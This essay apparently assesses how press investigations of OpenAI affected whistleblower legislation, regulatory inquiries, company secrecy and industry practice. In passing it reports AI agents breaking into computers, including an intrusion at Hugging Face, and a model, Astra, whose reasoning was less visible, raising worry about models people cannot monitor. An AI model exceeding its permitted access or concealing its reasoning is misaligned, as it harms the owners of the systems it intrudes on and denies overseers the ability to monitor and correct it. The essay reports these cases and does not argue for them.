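Most other federal AI bills have not passed either. At the beginning of August, a list of selected AI bills in Congress by the law firm Steptoe (2026) included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The whistleblower bill's delay is therefore weak evidence that the reporting did not influence lawmakers.

If passed, Grassley's bill would protect people whom existing law mostly leaves out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Rushing the tests on a new model may be dangerous without breaking any law. The bill would cover an employee who reasonably believed that there was a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies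 from using contracts signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration. OpenAI's exit agreement required arbitration for most disputes.

Grassley's office described the bill as protecting disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. Under that description, an employee who gave a harsh contract to a newspaper might not be protected, even though such a leak helped inspire the bill.

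The fraud research also gives reason to doubt that legal protection alone would bring many more people forward. Congress protected corporate whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this affected whether employees reported fraud. Financial rewards seem to work better. Under another federal law, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. The protections that Sayidali and colleagues describe in the AI bill are similar to those in Sarbanes-Oxley.

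California acted sooner, in September 2025, when its governor signed SB 53, a safety law for developers of the most capable models. A state senator had introduced a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before Piper's first article, but the governor vetoed it that September. California would probably have passed some AI safety law without the reporting, though the revelations about OpenAI may have made it easier to argue for protecting employees.

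SB 53 is also narrower than Grassley's bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who thought a week was too short to test GPT-4o could hardly have shown a danger on that scale.

Congress may yet replace the California law. In July 2026, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to the office of one of the bill's authors, the act would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The other author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package might be ready for a floor vote in December.

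### Official inquiries

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal duties and bargaining power that didn't depend on the press. OpenAI needed to satisfy them before it could restructure, and former employees and other critics were lobbying them directly. The reporting gave those critics material, and it may have affected the emphasis on safety in the final terms. In September 2025, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about Adam Raine's death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both of which newspapers had covered prominently in late August. But OpenAI had already agreed in May to leave the nonprofit in charge, so the August stories can't have prompted that concession.

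The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, told CBS News on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It did not name any article as the cause. The announcement followed a summer of stories about AI agents breaking into computers, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Older concerns about chatbots and vulnerable users may have mattered more, and the FTC could have learned about those from lawsuits and complaints as well as from newspapers.

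Reporters have had a more obvious effect on the questions that politicians ask. When House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 about the three dismissed researchers, they cited The New York Times' report on employees' ignored warnings. Such a letter takes a politician little effort, and the company can send a vague reply. When senators asked OpenAI in 2024 about computing power for safety research, it answered with only a looser version of its promise.

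### How campaigners reused the findings

Campaigners have compiled the reporting on OpenAI for legislators and regulators, few of whom will read three years of articles. The best-known compilation is the "OpenAI Files", which two watchdog groups released in June 2025. Nolan wrote that the groups wanted to raise awareness and propose reforms to the company's governance. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. The groups published while OpenAI was still negotiating its restructuring with the attorneys general, but there is no public sign that the compilation changed the terms.

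A compilation can bring old reporting back into the news. Nolan's Fortune article, which was about a new report, repeated a claim from Hao's *Empire of AI* that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Fortune's readers were therefore getting a private remark at third hand, from two people who now run a competitor.

Retelling can also make a story neater than it was. Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for the federal bill with Daniel Kokotajlo, who they say had to choose between nearly $2 million in equity and his right to warn the public. "He chose the warning," they write. Kokotajlo said at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say, only that he wanted to remain free to say it. His account is arguably a better argument for the bill, since people should not have to give up the right to criticise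 an employer before they know whether they will need it.

Campaigners have also taken the findings to people who could act on them. Piper could show what OpenAI's contract required, but she could not change the law. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate committee could ask for a specific bill, and Grassley could raise the problem with his colleagues.

### What stayed the same

Altman is still chief executive, despite the board's attempt to remove him in 2023, the many investigations that followed, and a trial in which former colleagues testified that he had been dishonest with them. The directors who trusted him least had left by June 2024, when Platformer observed that the new, more business-minded board had stood by him as questions about his business dealings mounted.

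OpenAI's employees could have forced Sam Altman out, since they had shown in November 2023 that they could bring him back. Platformer wrote that most of them seemed content, and jobs at the company remained highly sought after. They also had a strong financial interest in its success. The exit agreements were different because they threatened that interest, and OpenAI backed down within a week.

OpenAI kept growing throughout. According to Platformer, investors valued it at $90 billion less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and by May 2026 the figure was $852 billion. It might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but any such effect was small compared with the demand for its products. Some users switched to rivals in 2026, but there is no good evidence that they left because of what they had read about Altman.

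The reporting also did not restore the safety work it described. Kahn's article on the missing computing power came out after OpenAI had broken up the superalignment team, and the company did not bring the team back. According to Platformer, the same thing had happened before at Meta, Google and Twitter, where executives hired idealistic people to prevent harm and then gradually lost interest. When someone spoke out, the executives dissolved the team and said its work was now everyone's responsibility.

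The investigations still gave investors, employees and customers better information for their decisions, even if most have decided to stay, and sworn testimony has since confirmed much of what reporters wrote about Altman. But in three years, publication alone did not change who ran OpenAI or how fast it moved.

### Leaks and openness to outsiders

Reporting can also make a company more secretive. After The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model revealed less of its reasoning, the company opened the leak inquiry that ended with the dismissal of three safety researchers. Judged by the same test as the benefits, this harm is better supported by evidence than most of them. OpenAI said what it was investigating, and without the article there would have been no such leak to investigate. The reasons for the dismissals are still in dispute.

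The dismissals seem to have frightened others. In the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished, Tomek Korbak, one of the three, said that colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he has a dispute with the company, but the fear would be reasonable. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees who came forward under their own names said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. About 45% of all employee whistleblowers did not give their names.

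This secrecy also has causes other than the press. OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, a month before Piper's first article, and it would have kept the design of its models from competitors anyway. Employees can also become afraid for reasons unrelated to leaks. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague and denied that the firing was connected to her objections. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

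Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised a different worry about the Astra story. He called the reporting "confused" but was concerned that it could start a race among companies to build models that people can't monitor. If the story was right, competitors had learned that a less readable design could be more powerful, and even if it was wrong, they might pursue the idea for fear of falling behind. But the public had no other way to learn that researchers inside OpenAI were arguing over whether such designs were acceptable. Mikita Balesni, the dismissed researcher, had wanted companies to agree not to build them, and such an agreement is easier to reach when legislators know about the problem.

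Formal access for outsiders increased that autumn. Anthropic announced that staff of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, would get "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. OpenAI said it had run a trial in which researchers from METR and a second nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company. These steps followed a summer of alarming incidents, so neither press coverage nor the dismissals fully explain them.

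Both companies kept control over what the outsiders could learn or publish. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic told its employees not to discuss certain subjects with METR, including the architecture of its models, because of the risk of leaks. An arrangement like Anthropic's might therefore not reveal the kind of change that The Information reported at OpenAI, which concerned architecture. If employees also become more cautious about informal conversations, outside researchers could have better access to the labs' systems and still hear less about the decisions that worry the staff most.

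### Did the changes spread?

Anthropic is the best evidence that a change at OpenAI spread to a company nobody had investigated. It began removing non-disparagement clauses from its agreements in June 2024, within weeks of Piper's reports and before a forum user publicly accused it of using them. The timing suggests that someone at Anthropic read about OpenAI's contracts and checked the company's own. But Anthropic was unusually likely to notice the reports, because former OpenAI employees had founded it and it was recruiting from the same small group of researchers, who would have been asking about exit terms that summer.

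A company that sells image generators or business software might not have felt the same pressure. Its lawyers could have read Piper's articles and quietly rewritten its contracts, or they could have decided that nobody was likely to look. Outsiders would not see either response, because secrecy clauses can cover the agreements themselves. The newspaper study is some reason for pessimism, since it found that scrutiny seemed to restrain mainly the companies that the press was already watching.

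News of a technical failure spread between labs more easily than news of a problem with exit contracts. The intrusion at Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests within days, and several labs used the same testing firm, Irregular, which could warn them. The labs have no shared supplier for exit contracts that could do the same.

Legislation could affect companies that reporters never cover. Grassley's bill would cover employees and contractors of AI companies in general, so someone at a developer with 40 staff could use it, as could someone at OpenAI. SB 53 would help fewer of these workers because it focuses on the largest and most capable models.

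Researchers could use the newspaper study's method to test whether the exit-agreement story had a wider effect. They would collect exit contracts from before and after May 2024, both from AI developers that no newspaper had investigated and from similar technology companies outside AI. If lifelong bans on criticism became rarer at the AI developers but not at the other companies, Piper's reporting was probably part of the reason. Former employees could supply the contracts if their old employers had told them they were free to talk, as OpenAI eventually told most of its former employees.
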